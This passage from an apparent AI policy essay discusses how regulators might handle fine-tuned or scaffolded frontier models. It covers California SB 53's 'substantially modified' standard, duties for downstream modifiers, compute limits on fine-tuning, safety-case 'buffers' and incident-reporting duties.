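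Behaviour tests can catch a fine-tune that uses too little compute to trigger a compute test, but a firm can't use them to learn its duties until it has made the change. They may also measure the wrong abilities, since a model that has learned a lot about dangerous viruses might have almost the same four general scores as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred method isn't suited to narrow improvements, and suggest comparing individual answers when such improvements matter. To find a dangerous change in biology, testers would need to choose questions about dangerous biology. They might as well then test whether the model has crossed the biological threshold, without first deciding whether it is a new model.

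### Letting developers define a substantial change

California requires a new transparency report when a developer has "substantially modified" its model, but it sets no numerical threshold for this. The standard can therefore cover a change that uses little compute but has a large effect, which the one-third rule would miss. As in New York, however, the company that would have to write the report also decides whether the change is big enough to need one.

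SB 53 does little to cover changes made by anyone other than the model's developer. It is aimed at the developers of very large models, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model or builds scaffolding for it would normally have no duty to report, however much the model improved.

### Duties for the people who change models

Williams and colleagues consider placing duties directly on downstream developers, including people who build scaffolding. A regulator could require them to register, test the modified model, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. It could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer.

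The main difficulty is the number of people who modify models. Hugging Face reportedly hosts over 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others, according to Williams and colleagues. Most of the people who make these versions are harmless, and many couldn't afford serious tests. Some don't know enough about the original model to recognise a new risk, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues would therefore impose duties on modifiers only where a modification is likely enough to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and where regulating them as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

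They expect regulators will also need to make original developers deal with later modifications. A developer could vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for training on weapons data, or refuse fine-tunes above a set size. One of their examples is a limit of 10% of the original training compute. For the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute of a typical fine-tune, so the limit alone would stop very few fine-tunes.

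Their idea of a "buffer" is more promising. The original developer would leave room for likely modifications in its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, and would tell downstream developers when their changes probably exceeded that room. For capability thresholds, a developer might say that its finding covers fine-tuning with up to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a web browser and a code terminal, and 50 million tokens per task. A firm that stayed within those limits could rely on the finding, but one that planned to use 500 million tokens per task would have to test the resulting system or ask the developer to do so.

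The limits would not guarantee safety, since nobody can calculate the most capability a fine-tune might add. The developer would have to estimate it by fine-tuning the model and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer could also set very narrow limits to avoid responsibility for what its customers do, so the regulator would need to check that the limits covered how people actually use the model.

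Regulators could add a limited duty to report, which would be much less work than a full assessment by every modifier. A firm that sells a modified model or a scaffold, and sees it solve far more hacking challenges than the original developer reported, could have to tell that developer and the regulator within a few days. The developer could then repeat the test with its own staff and equipment. This duty would cover the application company in the fourth case, which has no duty now and may be the first to know. To avoid rewarding firms that don't test, the duty could include a short standard test for anyone selling agents built for hacking or laboratory work.
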